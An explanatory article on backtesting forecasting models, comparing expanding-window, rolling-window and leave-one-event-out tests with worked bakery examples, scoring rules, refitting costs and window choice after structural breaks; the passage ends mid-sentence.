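# Testing forecasting models on data that arrive over time: expanding windows, rolling windows and leave-one-event-out cross-validation

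## What a held-out test of a forecast measures

A forecasting model is a rule that turns past data into a statement about a later outcome, such as an estimate of next quarter's inflation or of hospital admissions for flu in January, or the probability that the home side wins on Saturday. Most such rules contain parameters, which are numbers the forecaster sets by fitting the rule to known outcomes. A held-out test is the usual way to find out how well the fitted rule forecasts. The forecaster sets some known outcomes aside, fits the model to the rest, forecasts the outcomes set aside and grades the forecasts. When data arrive in time order, or in clusters such as tournaments, careful forecasters can divide the same record differently and reach different verdicts on the same model.

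Suppose a baker decides each evening how many loaves to make the next day, using a formula fitted to past sales. That evening is the forecast origin, the date when the baker makes the forecast. Using any information that became known after the origin is leakage. The horizon is the time between the origin and the outcome. Here it is one day, though an order for flour might need a horizon of a month. To test the formula, the baker could fit it to sales from January to March and forecast sales for each day in April. That single split into a training part and a held-out part is a fold. A score is a number that grades a forecast against the outcome, and lower is better. If the baker runs this test in June, using the sales records as if forecasting on each of those evenings in April, it is a backtest. In a prospective test, the baker writes down a forecast tonight and checks it after closing time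 tomorrow. Prospective tests are slow, but they leave far less room for self-deception, because by June the baker knows that April was hot and may have chosen a formula that does well in heat.

### Two scores

For a quantity such as loaves sold, the most common score is the squared error, (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the forecast and y is the outcome. If the forecast is 120 loaves and customers buy 110, the squared error is 100. Large misses dominate the average because one miss of 20 loaves adds as much to it as four misses of 10.

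A football forecast is a set of probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and the standard score there is the ranked probability score (RPS). For three outcomes, the general formula in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italian league matches, reduces to

RPS = ½ [(h − H)² + (h + d − H − D)²]

Here h and d are the forecast probabilities of a home win and a draw. H is 1 if the home side won, D is 1 if the match was drawn, and each is 0 otherwise. The first square is the squared error of the probability of a home win, and the second is that of the probability that the home side avoids defeat. Suppose the forecast is 60% home, 30% draw, 10% away. A home win gives ½ (0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.085, a draw gives ½ (0.6² + 0.1²) = 0.185, and an away win gives ½ (0.6² + 0.9²) = 0.585.

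A forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third has an RPS of 5/18 (about 0.278) when either side wins and 1/9 (about 0.111) when the match is drawn. This forecast is a useful benchmark, but its average score depends on the share of draws. The average is 0.236 if a quarter of the matches are drawn and 0.278 if none are. A model's average RPS therefore means little without the benchmark's average on the same matches.

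RPS treats the outcomes as ordered. This makes sense because, as Wheatcroft explains in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019), visitors who trail by one goal need one more for a draw and two more for a win. Wheatcroft nonetheless opposes the score. According to *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026), Wheatcroft's later work found that log loss, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, identifies the better forecaster more efficiently than RPS. RPS does have the property that matters most: a forecaster minimises the expected score by stating the true probabilities, as *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018) notes.

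### Why error on the fitted data is too low

Forecasting models are tested on held-out data because their error on the data used to fit them is usually lower than their error on new data. Suppose a model forecasts the next value as the average of the n values so far, and the values are independent with the same mean and variance σ². The average minimizes the mean squared error on the values used to compute it, fitting them even better than the true mean does, so its expected mean squared error on those values is σ²(1 − 1/n). A new value wasn't used to compute the average, and the average usually differs slightly from the true mean, so the expected squared error on a new value is σ²(1 + 1/n). With five observations, the expected squared error is 0.8σ² on the fitted data and 1.2σ² on the next observation.

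Statisticians call this gap between training error and test error "optimism" (Wager, 2019, *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*). It grows with the number of parameters. For a linear regression with p coefficients fitted by least squares to n observations, it equals 2pσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. This is the correction used in Mallows's Cp. With ten coefficients and forty observations, the gap is half of σ². The formula applies to new outcomes at the same inputs. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that the gap is larger on average when the inputs are also new.

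Holding data out removes the optimism but introduces a smaller error in the opposite direction. In *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, Stone (1974) calculated the effect of leaving out each value in turn and forecasting it with the simple average of the others. With five values, the expected score is 1.25σ², slightly above the true 1.2σ², because each forecast uses only four values. Stone considered this conservatism a small drawback. The same is true of most models. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), cross-validation typically overstates the error of the model fitted to all the data, because accuracy generally improves with more data.

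### The quantity to estimate

Tomorrow the baker will use a formula fitted to every page of the ledger, so a test should estimate the expected score, on the next period or event, of the model fitted to all data available today. Clark and McCracken (2010) reach this target in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, a survey of such tests in economics. They start with tomorrow's squared error and, because the forecaster can't know it today, replace it with its expected value. The forecaster can't observe the expected value either, but can estimate it by going back to observation R in a record of T observations, forecasting the next one, moving forward a step, and repeating up to the present. The estimate is the average of those T − R squared errors, used, in their words, "with the hope that this sample average provides some information".

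The average error in a backtest measures the past performance of a series of models, each fitted to less data than the model in use. If the model is a simple average, with twenty values and a first forecast after five, the backtest has an expected squared error of 1.098σ², against 1.05σ² for the average of all twenty. No forecast can remove the σ² itself, so the backtest roughly doubles the part of the error that comes from estimation. The difference is small here because the model has one parameter, but it is larger for models with many. A simple model may therefore do better in the backtest even when a complex one, fitted to the full record, would forecast better tomorrow. Starting later brings the tested models closer to the one in use but leaves fewer forecasts to average. Clark and McCracken found little guidance on that trade-off, and the applied studies they found ranged from one test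 observation per twenty training observations to ten test observations per training observation.

The test outcomes also come from different periods than the ones the model will forecast. If the past decade was calm and the next year is turbulent, the backtest will overstate the model's future accuracy, and adjusting for sample size will not correct this.

Reports of held-out tests can also confuse the score of one fitted model with the expected score of the fitting method over many possible data sets. Suppose the same bakery existed in a hundred similar towns. Applying one fitting method to each town's ledger would produce a hundred slightly different formulas, and the method's average error across the towns would generally differ from the error of this baker's formula. Bates and colleagues proved that, for least-squares regression with independent, normally distributed noise, cross-validation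 estimates the average error across towns better than it estimates the error of one town's formula. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the misses left over after fitting, while the true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, and in this setting residuals and coefficients are independent once the inputs are given. A baker who wants to know the error of one particular formula would therefore do just as well with the cross-validation score from another town that had the same weather and holidays. A single split into training and test data has the same limitation.

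The theorem is about independent data, but putting the data in time order does not obviously fix the problem that a held-out score describes a forecasting method better than it describes any one set of fitted coefficients. Most forecasters can tolerate this because they refit every week or every season, and so use the method for longer than any one set of coefficients. It matters more for someone who is about to fit a model once and use it for years.

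### What time order and clusters do to a shuffled test

Ordinary cross-validation splits the observations at random into, say, ten folds, tests the model on each fold after training it on the others, and averages the scores. Arlot and Celisse explain in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) that the held-out part can stand in for new data if it is independent of the training part and has the same distribution. Data that arrive over time tend to violate both conditions.

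Autocorrelation, the correlation between values of a series at different times, means that the observations are not independent. Bread sales on a hot Tuesday resemble those of the Monday before and the Wednesday after, and a shuffled test that holds out Tuesday usually leaves both neighbours in the training data. Suppose each day's sales correlate at 0.8 with the previous day's, and earlier days add no information. The best forecast of tomorrow's sales from today's then has an expected squared error of 36% of the series' variance, compared with 22% for the best estimate of a missing day from the days on either side. A method that can use both neighbours, such as a smooth curve drawn through the dates, will therefore score better in the shuffled test than it can when forecasting.

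Clustering also breaks independence because outcomes in the same cluster share conditions. From here on, an event means a cluster of outcomes such as one tournament, flu season or election. Matches at one World Cup share a climate and a set of squads, and polls that understate a party in one state have often understated it in others. Shuffling spreads each event across the folds, so the model forecasts some of a tournament's matches after training on others, whose results would not be available before the tournament starts. The same problem arises outside forecasting. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models of small drones in flight, separates a test on further stretches of a recording already used in training from a test on a new flight, and treats only the new flight as evidence about new flights. The usual remedy is to keep all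 rows from one group on the same side of the split, an option in software such as the R package *fastml* (2026).

The same-distribution condition fails when a series is not stationary. A stationary series has a mean, variance and autocorrelation that do not change over time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses a stricter definition, in which the joint distribution of any stretch of the series is the same wherever the stretch begins. A stationary series can still be strongly autocorrelated, so non-stationarity and autocorrelation are separate problems. Daily sales at a bakery with a growing number of customers are not stationary under either definition. In a shuffled test, most held-out days lie inside the range of the training days, with lower sales before them and higher sales after, but tomorrow lies at the edge of that range or past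 it. Hewamalage and colleagues show examples of machine-learning models that can barely forecast above the highest values in their training data when fitted to a steadily rising series without adjustment for the rise, a fault that shuffling would hide.

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, such as a rival shop opening across the street in May. It abruptly violates the same-distribution condition. Shuffling puts days from after the opening into the training data of every fold, so no fold reproduces the baker's situation just after the opening, when the formula had been fitted entirely to the old conditions. A test in time order does reproduce it, but only once per break, and how a formula performs after one break is weak evidence of how it will perform after the next.

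### How forecasters came to test in time order

In 1974, Stone already called sample splitting an old idea. He traced random splits to a 1931 study in education, and preferred the word "assessment" to "validation" because "validation" had "a ring of excessive confidence about it". By then, forecasters were already testing methods from successive starting dates. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, Armstrong and Grohman (1972) forecast US air travel up to 1968 from each year from 1962 to 1967 in turn, which made 21 forecasts per method. The average error was 5.8% for their econometric model, 19.3% for a constant growth rate taken from the latest ten years, and 28.1% for the Federal Aviation Administration's experts. The comparison was not quite even, because the agency had published its forecasts at the time, while Armstrong and Grohman built their model after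 the events. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but say in their defence that they were not experts on air travel. Hindsight may explain part of the econometric model's lead, but hardly all of the agency's error, since the constant growth rate was also more accurate than the agency.

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out a theory of testing forecasts in sequence and called the approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". As Dawid and Vovk later put it in *Prequential probability*, the approach turns any method of inference into a forecasting system and judges it by its sequence of one-step-ahead forecasts. Unlike cross-validation, it never uses two observations to forecast each other. Tashman (2000) complained that researchers had never formally analysed how to set up such tests, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. Tashman advised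 forecasting from many origins, re-estimating the model's coefficients as the origin moves, and using more than one test period.

Most current tests use one of three schemes. In an expanding-window test, the forecaster refits the model at each forecast origin on all data up to that origin. In a rolling-window test, the forecaster refits it at each origin on a fixed number of the most recent observations. In a leave-one-event-out test, the forecaster holds out each event in turn and forecasts it with a model fitted to all the others, both earlier and later.

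## The three procedures worked through on eight events

Suppose the baker also runs a stall at an annual fair, and has sold 10, 11, 9, 12, 14, 15, 17 and 16 dozen loaves at the eight fairs so far. Each fair is an event with a single outcome. A simple model forecasts sales at a fair as the mean of sales in the training data. The baker wants to know how large the model's error is likely to be at fair 9.

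An expanding-window test goes like this:

1. Choose a first origin, here just after fair 3.
2. Fit the model to every event up to the origin.
3. Forecast the next event and score the forecast.
4. Move the origin forward by one event and return to step 2, until no outcomes remain.
5. Average the scores.

A rolling-window test needs a window length as well, here three fairs:

1. Choose a window length w and a first origin with at least w events behind it.
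2. Fit the model to the latest w events only.
3. Forecast the next event and score the forecast.
4. Move the origin forward by one event, which adds the newest event to the window and drops the oldest, and return to step 2.
5. Average the scores.

A leave-one-event-out test has no origin:

1. Set aside one event, with all its outcomes.
2. Fit the model to all the other events, earlier and later.
3. Forecast the event set aside and score the forecast.
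4. Put the event back, set aside another and return to step 2, until every event has had its turn.
5. Average the scores.

Each fair has only one outcome, so leave-one-event-out is the same here as ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation. The table gives each forecast and its error (sales minus forecast) in dozens of loaves.

| Fair | Sold | Expanding: forecast | Error | Rolling: forecast | Error | Leave-one-out: forecast | Error |
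|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – | – | – | 13.43 | −3.43 |
| 2 | 11 | – | – | – | – | 13.29 | −2.29 |
| 3 | 9 | – | – | – | – | 13.57 | −4.57 |
| 4 | 12 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 13.14 | −1.14 |
| 5 | 14 | 10.50 | 3.50 | 10.67 | 3.33 | 12.86 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11.20 | 3.80 | 11.67 | 3.33 | 12.71 | 2.29 |
| 7 | 17 | 11.83 | 5.17 | 13.67 | 3.33 | 12.43 | 4.57 |
| 8 | 16 | 12.57 | 3.43 | 15.33 | 0.67 | 12.57 | 3.43 |
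| **Mean squared error, fairs 4–8** | | | **13.83** | | **7.56** | | **8.10** |
| **Mean squared error, all fairs** | | | – | | – | | **9.80** |

### Why the scores differ

All five expanding-window errors are positive, because sales drift upward and the mean lags behind them. The average error is 3.58 dozen, and its square, 12.81, makes up nearly all of the mean squared error of 13.83. If sales rise steadily, the mean of the last n fairs equals sales at the midpoint of those fairs, which is (n + 1)/2 fairs before the next one. The expanding mean is therefore two fairs out of date when it forecasts fair 4 and four fairs out of date when it forecasts fair 8, while the three-fair mean is always two fairs out of date. The straight line that best fits the baker's sales rises by about 1.1 dozen per fair, so a lag of two fairs makes the forecast about 2.2 dozen too low, and a lag of four makes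 it about 4.4 dozen too low.

Leave-one-out mostly interpolates. To forecast fair 5 it uses fairs 1 to 4 and 6 to 8, whose average position is only about half a fair earlier than fair 5. The forecast of 12.86 therefore uses sales of 15, 17 and 16 dozen that the baker could not have known before fair 5. A forecast of fair 9 could not use any later sales. At fair 8 the advantage disappears, because leave-one-out and the expanding window both train on fairs 1 to 7 and give the same forecast. The leave-one-out forecasts are too high for the first four fairs and too low for the last four, and the errors cancel exactly, so a baker who checked only the average error would see no sign of a lag.

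The scores of 13.83 and 9.80 are not directly comparable, because only leave-one-out scores fairs 1 to 3. On the five fairs that all three tests score, leave-one-out gives 8.10, so the gap is 5.73 rather than 4.03.

None of the three scores is a good estimate of the forecast error at fair 9. If sales stay on the best-fitting line, the baker will sell about 17.9 dozen. The mean of all eight fairs is 13, which would miss by 4.9 and give a squared error of about 24. The expanding-window score is the closest to that error but is still far too low, because the mean falls further behind sales with every fair. The mean of the last three fairs is 16, which would give a squared error of about 3.7, so the rolling-window score is too high.

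If sales were instead steady, meaning independent with a constant mean and variance σ², the expected scores on fairs 4 to 8 would be 1.22σ² for the expanding window, 1.33σ² for the rolling window and 1.14σ² for leave-one-out. The model the baker will use, which forecasts fair 9 from the mean of all eight fairs, would have an expected squared error of 1.125σ². Leave-one-out comes closest to this figure, which explains its appeal for exchangeable events, those whose order carries no information.

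### Settings of a forward test

Expanding and rolling windows both move forward in time and require the forecaster to choose a first origin, a step between origins, a horizon and a rule for refitting. With T observations, a first origin after observation R, a horizon of h and a step of s, the number of origins with a complete set of outcomes is (T − R − h)/s, rounded down, plus one. The baker has (8 − 3 − 1)/1 + 1 = 5 origins.

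The choice of first origin alone can change the score a lot. The baker's expanding-window test gives 10.34 if it starts after fair 1, 13.83 after fair 3 and 17.63 after fair 5, because a later start keeps only the fairs where the lag is long. On steady data, an early start would worsen the score instead, because the first forecasts would be based on one or two observations. Hewamalage and colleagues mention a compromise for short series, which is to begin with an expanding window and switch to a rolling one later.

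Some tests use a single origin. This is quick and suits competitions, because the organisers can keep the outcomes secret, but each series yields only one forecast at each horizon. A baker who tested only from the origin after fair 6 would report a squared error of 26.69, compared with 11.76 from the next origin alone. In *Rolling Origin* (2025), Svetunkov points out that with a single origin an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model beat a better one.

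**Step.** A step of one uses every available origin. Longer steps save computing time and can keep the test periods from overlapping, but they affect which months are tested. *Expanding window approach* (Häußer, 2026) tests two monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, with a first window of 120 months, a horizon of 18 months and a step of 18 months. One series has 186 months and yields three origins, and the other has 168 months and yields two. In both, the last twelve months are not scored because they are too short for another 18-month forecast. Starting the test twelve months later would have included them and kept the same number of origins. The origins also alternate between June and December, so the one-month-ahead score covers only Januaries and Julys, and differences between horizons are partly differences between months. A step of one month would fix this, but neighbouring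 origins would then share 17 of their 18 outcomes, so the extra scores would add much less evidence than the same number of independent scores.

The forecast horizon should match the decision. If the baker has to order flour two fairs ahead, the mean squared error of the expanding mean on fairs 5 to 8 rises from 16.28 to 21.81. Averaging across horizons can mix different problems. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that short-term autocorrelation may dominate a forecast one step ahead but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most.

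Near the end of the record, the forecaster must also decide whether to use origins for which only some outcomes are available. Svetunkov gives an example with 25 observations, eight origins and forecasts one to three steps ahead. Starting after observation 15 gives eight forecasts at each horizon. Starting after observation 17 gives every forecast more training data, but only the one-step horizon still has eight forecasts, while the two-step horizon has seven and the three-step horizon has six. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because they come from different origins. Some forecasters also leave a gap between the training data and the outcome, for example when final figures arrive late.

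**Refitting.** When the origin moves, the forecaster can refit the model or only feed it the new data. Tashman called the first recalibrating and the second updating. Suppose the baker forecasts half of last year's sales plus eight dozen. The baker can update this rule by entering each new year's sales, or recalibrate it by also re-estimating the "half" and the "eight". A training mean has no such input, so without refitting the baker's forecast would stay at 10, and the mean squared error on fairs 4 to 8 would be 26.00 instead of 13.83. A rule that repeats the last outcome has nothing to refit, and has a mean squared error of 3.80 with updating alone.

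According to Hewamalage and colleagues, forecasters usually refit traditional models at every origin, but they mostly feed new data to machine-learning models and retrain them only periodically. Refitting can change a model's form as well as its coefficients. Häußer lets software choose the form of an ARIMA model, a type of model that forecasts from recent values and recent errors, and for one series the software chose a different form at each of the three origins. Such a test evaluates the whole routine of choosing and fitting a model. The backtest should follow the routine the forecaster will use in practice. If the baker will refit only every third year, the backtest should also refit every third year, not annually.

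### Scores by origin

The baker's figure of 13.83 comes from forecasts based on the means of three, four, five, six and seven fairs. None of those forecasts used the mean of eight fairs, which the baker will use for the next one.

Plotting the score against the origin separates them again. On steady data, the curve should fall towards a floor as the training data grow, apart from noise. If it is still falling at the last origin, the overall average probably overstates the current model's error, and the later origins are a better guide. If it has levelled off, the mixing does little harm. The baker's squared errors are 4.00, 12.25, 14.44, 26.69 and 11.76. They rise until the last origin, where they fall. For most of the record, then, more data went with worse forecasts, which suggests that the old data are misleading.

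The curve also rises and falls with the difficulty of each period. A second curve, from a model with a constant amount of training data, helps separate this effect from that of adding data. The three-fair mean has squared errors of 4.00, 11.11, 11.11, 11.11 and 0.44 on the same fairs. Both models did better at fair 8, when sales fell only from 17 to 16, so the final drop in the expanding curve is due more to an easy year than to any improvement in the model.

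Häußer's scores for the longer series show how much an average can hide. The scores measure percentage error, scaled by the size of both the forecast and the outcome.

| Method | First origin | Second origin | Third origin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 33.8 | 12.8 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Exponential smoothing (weights recent values most) | 15.8 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 21.4 |
| Same month of the previous year | 27.3 | 15.2 | 29.0 | 23.8 |

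ARIMA was the most accurate method at two of the three origins but the least accurate on average. It may have needed more than ten years of data, or it may just have done unusually badly in 2011 and 2012. Three origins are too few to tell which, and someone who saw only the averages would not know that ARIMA's rank changed from one origin to another.

This problem is worse in tests with few observations. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six ways of forecasting how language models would score on standard benchmarks. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The average over the three tests therefore combines fits to roughly 10, 19 and 29 language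 models. When they compared the full methods, they scored only frontier language models, meaning those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten, which left even fewer test points.

Forecasting a benchmark score directly from the release date gave a root mean squared error of 0.125, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. A two-step method, which predicted a summary of a model's scores on several benchmarks from its release date and then the target score from that summary, reduced the error to 0.082. The error was 0.095 when the intermediate step used ratings from human votes between pairs of answers. Pimpale and colleagues chose the ratings for their real forecasts because they were public for nearly all frontier models, which is a sensible reason given that the two errors differ by only 0.013.

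The forecast horizon is the weaker part of the test. Some test periods lasted only two months, but the paper, published in February 2025, forecast scores for January 2026, including 87% on a software-engineering benchmark for the best-configured agents. The forecasts were also for agents carrying out long tasks, whereas the backtest used other kinds of benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that there was little evidence about accuracy over longer periods. The backtest gives some support for the choice of method, but very little indication of how large an error to expect eleven months ahead.

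### The cost of refitting

Refitting at every origin takes the baker negligible computing time. A retailer with millions of series needs far more, both in the test and in daily use, so it matters whether frequent refitting improves the forecasts. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, compared schedules on large sets of monthly and daily series, from choosing and fitting the model afresh at every review to never updating it. Intermediate schedules, such as re-estimating some parameters while keeping the same form of model, gave similar or better accuracy with much less computation.

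In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) asked the same question about global models, which learn from all the series in a data set at once. The daily data were 28,298 series of product sales in Walmart stores, and the weekly data were 15,053 series from online sellers. Zanotti used an expanding window with a step of one, a horizon of 28 days or 13 weeks, and a test period of a full year so that the result would not depend on a single season. He varied the retraining interval from one week to the whole year.

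On the daily data, retraining hardly affected point forecasts, which are single best estimates, and had a small effect on probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of possible outcomes. The table shows the errors of XGBoost, a method that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, and the computing cost averaged over all eight models tested on these data. Zanotti scaled the costs to a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, paying $3.50 per hour of computing.

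| Retraining interval | Point error | Probabilistic error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.738 | 0.245 | $754,922 |
| 30 days | 0.738 | 0.247 | $379,746 |
| 90 days | 0.738 | 0.251 | $300,058 |
| 364 days (trained once) | 0.736 | 0.254 | $269,733 |

Retraining monthly instead of weekly halved the average computing time and raised XGBoost's probabilistic error by less than 1%. The saving depended heavily on the type of model. LightGBM, another tree method, went from 12.3 hours to 3.7, while a temporal convolutional network went only from 9.3 hours to 7.0. The network still took 6.3 hours when trained just once, so most of its time must have gone into producing forecasts, which less frequent retraining does not reduce.

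The weekly results are harder to interpret. Average cost fell from $259,149 with weekly retraining to $69,782 with retraining every four weeks, but one slow method, random forests, accounts for more than 60% of the first figure. Some models became more accurate with less retraining. The point error of NHITS, a neural network, fell from 1.705 to 1.451 when it was never retrained. Stable demand could explain why retraining didn't help, but not why it made forecasts so much worse. Zanotti notes that these data came without reference settings for the models, and poor settings seem a more likely cause than any advantage of older data. Two other networks had a point error of 1.960 at every retraining interval, which suggests that fitting barely affected their point forecasts. However, their probabilistic errors were more than 12% higher with no retraining than with weekly retraining. Zanotti's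 summary that probabilistic accuracy typically drops by no more than 5% or 6% fits the daily data better than the weekly data.

In *The cost of ensembling* (2025), Zanotti extended the comparison to averages of several models on the same two data sets. Retraining less often again reduced computation with little loss of accuracy, especially for point forecasts. Zanotti acknowledges that both studies cover retail demand without strong drift. The baker's sales do drift, and never refitting the model nearly doubles the mean squared error. A monthly schedule is a reasonable starting point for a large retailer with stable demand, but it may not suit other forecasters, who can test two or three schedules on their own data.

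### Reweighting instead of refitting

Refitting is especially slow for Bayesian models. A Bayesian fit usually produces thousands of draws, each a set of parameter values plausible given the data, and computing new draws for every origin can take hours or days. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019) describe a shortcut in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*. They use "leave-future-out" for tests that forecast later observations from earlier ones, and the exact test that their shortcut approximates uses an expanding window.

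The shortcut keeps the old draws and changes their weights. Suppose that after three fairs the baker's fit consists of three equally plausible draws for average sales, 9, 10 and 11 dozen, and that sales vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 dozen. The baker then sells 12 dozen at fair 4. Each draw's new weight is proportional to the probability density of selling 12 dozen if that draw were the true average, so the weights become 18%, 33% and 49%. The weighted average moves from 10 to 10.31 dozen without a new fit, and the baker can use the weighted draws to forecast fair 5.

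Reweighting fails once the data move too far from the draws. After fairs 5 and 6, the draw at 11 carries 91% of the weight, while the average of the six outcomes is 11.83, beyond any of the draws. With thousands of draws the failure is less obvious, so the method includes a diagnostic. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. It uses this distribution to smooth them, and takes its shape parameter, k, as a measure of how far a few draws dominate. The full procedure is as follows:

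1. Fit the model to the first L observations, where L is the fewest that allow a sensible forecast, and score the first forecast.
2. Add the next observation and reweight the draws by the density they gave to all observations since the last fit.
3. If k is at most 0.7, score the next forecast using the weighted draws.
4. If k is above 0.7, refit the model to all observations so far and score the next forecast using the new draws.
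5. Return to step 2 until the outcomes run out.

Bürkner and colleagues tried this on 98 annual water levels of Lake Huron, with L set to 20. They scored forecasts by the sum of their log densities at the actual outcomes, where higher is better. Refitting at every origin gave −93.48, and the shortcut gave −93.62 with 3 refits over 78 forecasts. Ordinary leave-one-out gave −88.9, which overstated the model's forecasting accuracy because later water levels helped to forecast earlier ones. On a record of cherry-blossom dates in Kyoto that goes back to the ninth century, the shortcut needed 6 refits over 727 forecasts and scored −2344.9, against −2345.7 for refitting at every origin. Across their experiments, the shortcut reduced computing time by a factor of roughly 25 to 100.

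The approximation is less reliable at longer horizons. For Lake Huron levels four years ahead, its total score was still close to that of the exact test (−412.78 against −411.41), but some individual forecasts had noticeably different scores. The approximation also needs more refits if it starts from a fit to the whole record and removes observations one at a time. In simulations with the same threshold of 0.7, going backward required refits at up to 9% of observations, compared with at most 2% going forward. Draws based on the whole record are tightly bunched, and weights can do little to spread them out, whereas weights can narrow the widely spread draws from a fit to few observations as more data arrive.

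## How much of the past to train on

The baker's rolling window beat the expanding window because sales were rising, but it would have done worse on steady sales. Whether old observations help therefore depends on how much the process generating the data has changed since. Forecasters tend to use rolling windows for financial series and expanding windows for macroeconomic ones. *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts* (Clark and McCracken, 2004) suggests that this may simply be because financial series are longer.

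### The trade-off after one break

Suppose daily sales vary independently around a level with noise variance s², and the level shifts by d when a rival shop opens. The baker forecasts tomorrow's sales as the mean of the last w days, of which m came before the shift. Those m days differ from the new level by d on average, so the mean has a bias of md/w. Noise in the w days gives the mean a variance of s²/w. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the excess squared error, which comes on top of the noise in tomorrow's own sales:

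excess = (md/w)² + s²/w

Suppose s² is 1 squared dozen and the rival opened 20 days ago. If d is 1 dozen, a 20-day window has no bias and an excess of 0.05. An 80-day window includes 60 days from before the opening, so its excess is 0.575, of which 0.5625 is squared bias and 0.0125 is variance. If d is only 0.2 dozen, the 80-day window's squared bias falls to 0.0225 and its total excess to 0.035, which is less than the 20-day window's 0.05. The two windows tie when d is about 0.26 dozen, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of daily sales.

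A window of some other length may be better than both. If v days have passed since the shift, the excess is lowest when old days make up a share s²/(2vd²) of the window. For d = 1 the share is 2.5%, or about half a day of old data, so the baker can ignore the old data. For d = 0.2 it is 62.5%, so the best window is about 53 days long and its excess is 0.034. For shifts below 0.16 the formula gives a share above 100%, and the baker should train on the whole record, however long it is.

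This calculation is for a single evening. A rolling window of fixed length is used at every origin, including those just after a break, when nearly all of its data are out of date. Over the first w forecasts after a shift of size d, the squared bias adds up to about d²w/3. For d = 1, that is about 7 with the 20-day window and 27 with the 80-day window. The longer window's lower variance reduces the expected squared error by 0.0375 a day, so its total error is lower only if breaks are more than about 530 days apart. If a shift of size d comes every L days, the best fixed length is about s√(3L)/d, as long as that is less than L. With one shift a year, this gives 33 days for shifts of one dozen and 165 days for shifts of 0.2. Some tests of whether two forecasts differ in accuracy require a fixed window length, which may be a separate reason to use one.

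### When the date of the break is unknown

Most forecasters know neither the date nor the size of a break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derived the best share of pre-break data to use in regression models, then compared their formula with methods that require less information. The best share is larger when the break is recent, when it has little effect on the forecast at today's inputs, or when outcomes became noisier after it.

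One of their methods is to estimate the date of the break with a statistical test and drop everything before it. Another is to also estimate the size of the break and the noise on each side, then apply the formula. A forecaster who does not want to estimate a date can instead backtest every starting point for the training data on the last stretch of the record and keep the best. The forecaster can also keep all the starting points and average the resulting forecasts, equally or with more weight on those with lower recent errors.

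Pesaran and Timmermann tested these methods on 5,000 simulated series of 100 observations for each type of break. The table below covers a case where the outcome depends partly on its previous value, and the coefficient on that value falls from 0.9 to 0.7. It shows each method's mean squared error divided by that of an expanding window, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Method | No break | Break 75 periods ago | Break 50 periods ago | Break 25 periods ago |
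|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break data only, true date | – | 0.717 | 0.603 | 0.568 |
| Post-break data only, estimated date | 1.017 | 0.740 | 0.630 | 0.649 |
| Formula, estimated date and size | 1.017 | 0.744 | 0.640 | 0.686 |
| Best starting point in a backtest | 1.032 | 0.739 | 0.623 | 0.815 |
| Equal average over starting points | 1.030 | 0.736 | 0.666 | 0.732 |
| Average weighted by recent errors | 1.014 | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.884 |

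All the methods lost little accuracy when there was no break and gained a good deal when there was one. The formula never did better than dropping the old data, even though the paper's main theoretical result is that some old data can help. Pesaran and Timmermann attribute this to errors in the estimated date and size of the break. The formula helps little when the break is large, as the bakery example shows, and a small break is very hard to estimate.

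The backtest of starting points did badly after a recent break because every window it tried included data from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann reserved the last 25 observations for scoring and required at least 10 for the first fit, so the latest possible starting point was observation 65, while the break came after observation 75. A shorter scoring period would allow later starting points but make the ranking noisier.

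Dropping the data before an estimated break can make forecasts worse. When only the noise changed, with its standard deviation rising from 1 to 4 in the last 25 periods, doing so raised the mean squared error by 21% compared with an expanding window. This happened because the old data were still valid and less noisy than the new. The equal average raised the error by only 4%. This method needs just a minimum window length, which Pesaran and Timmermann suggest setting to at least two or three times the number of parameters. It is a sensible default for someone who suspects a break but can't date it.

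### When the process drifts

When a bakery's sales rise steadily, there is no break date to estimate. If the level changes by b each period, the mean of the last w outcomes lags by (w + 1)/2 periods, and its excess squared error is b²(w + 1)²/4 + s²/w, where s² is the noise variance. For the baker's eight fairs, b is about 1.1 dozen and s² about 1.6, so the excess is 2.8 for a window of one fair, 3.5 for two and 5.3 for three. This is why repeating the last outcome beat the three-fair mean. The best window is roughly the cube root of 2s²/b², so halving the drift lengthens it by about 60%.

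Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, studied regressions whose coefficients change smoothly over the record. They proved that the best window is proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the number of observations. If the same total change is spread over eight times as many observations, the best window is four times as long. The constant of proportionality depends on the unknown drift, so the result does not give a length by itself. Their procedure for finding one is:

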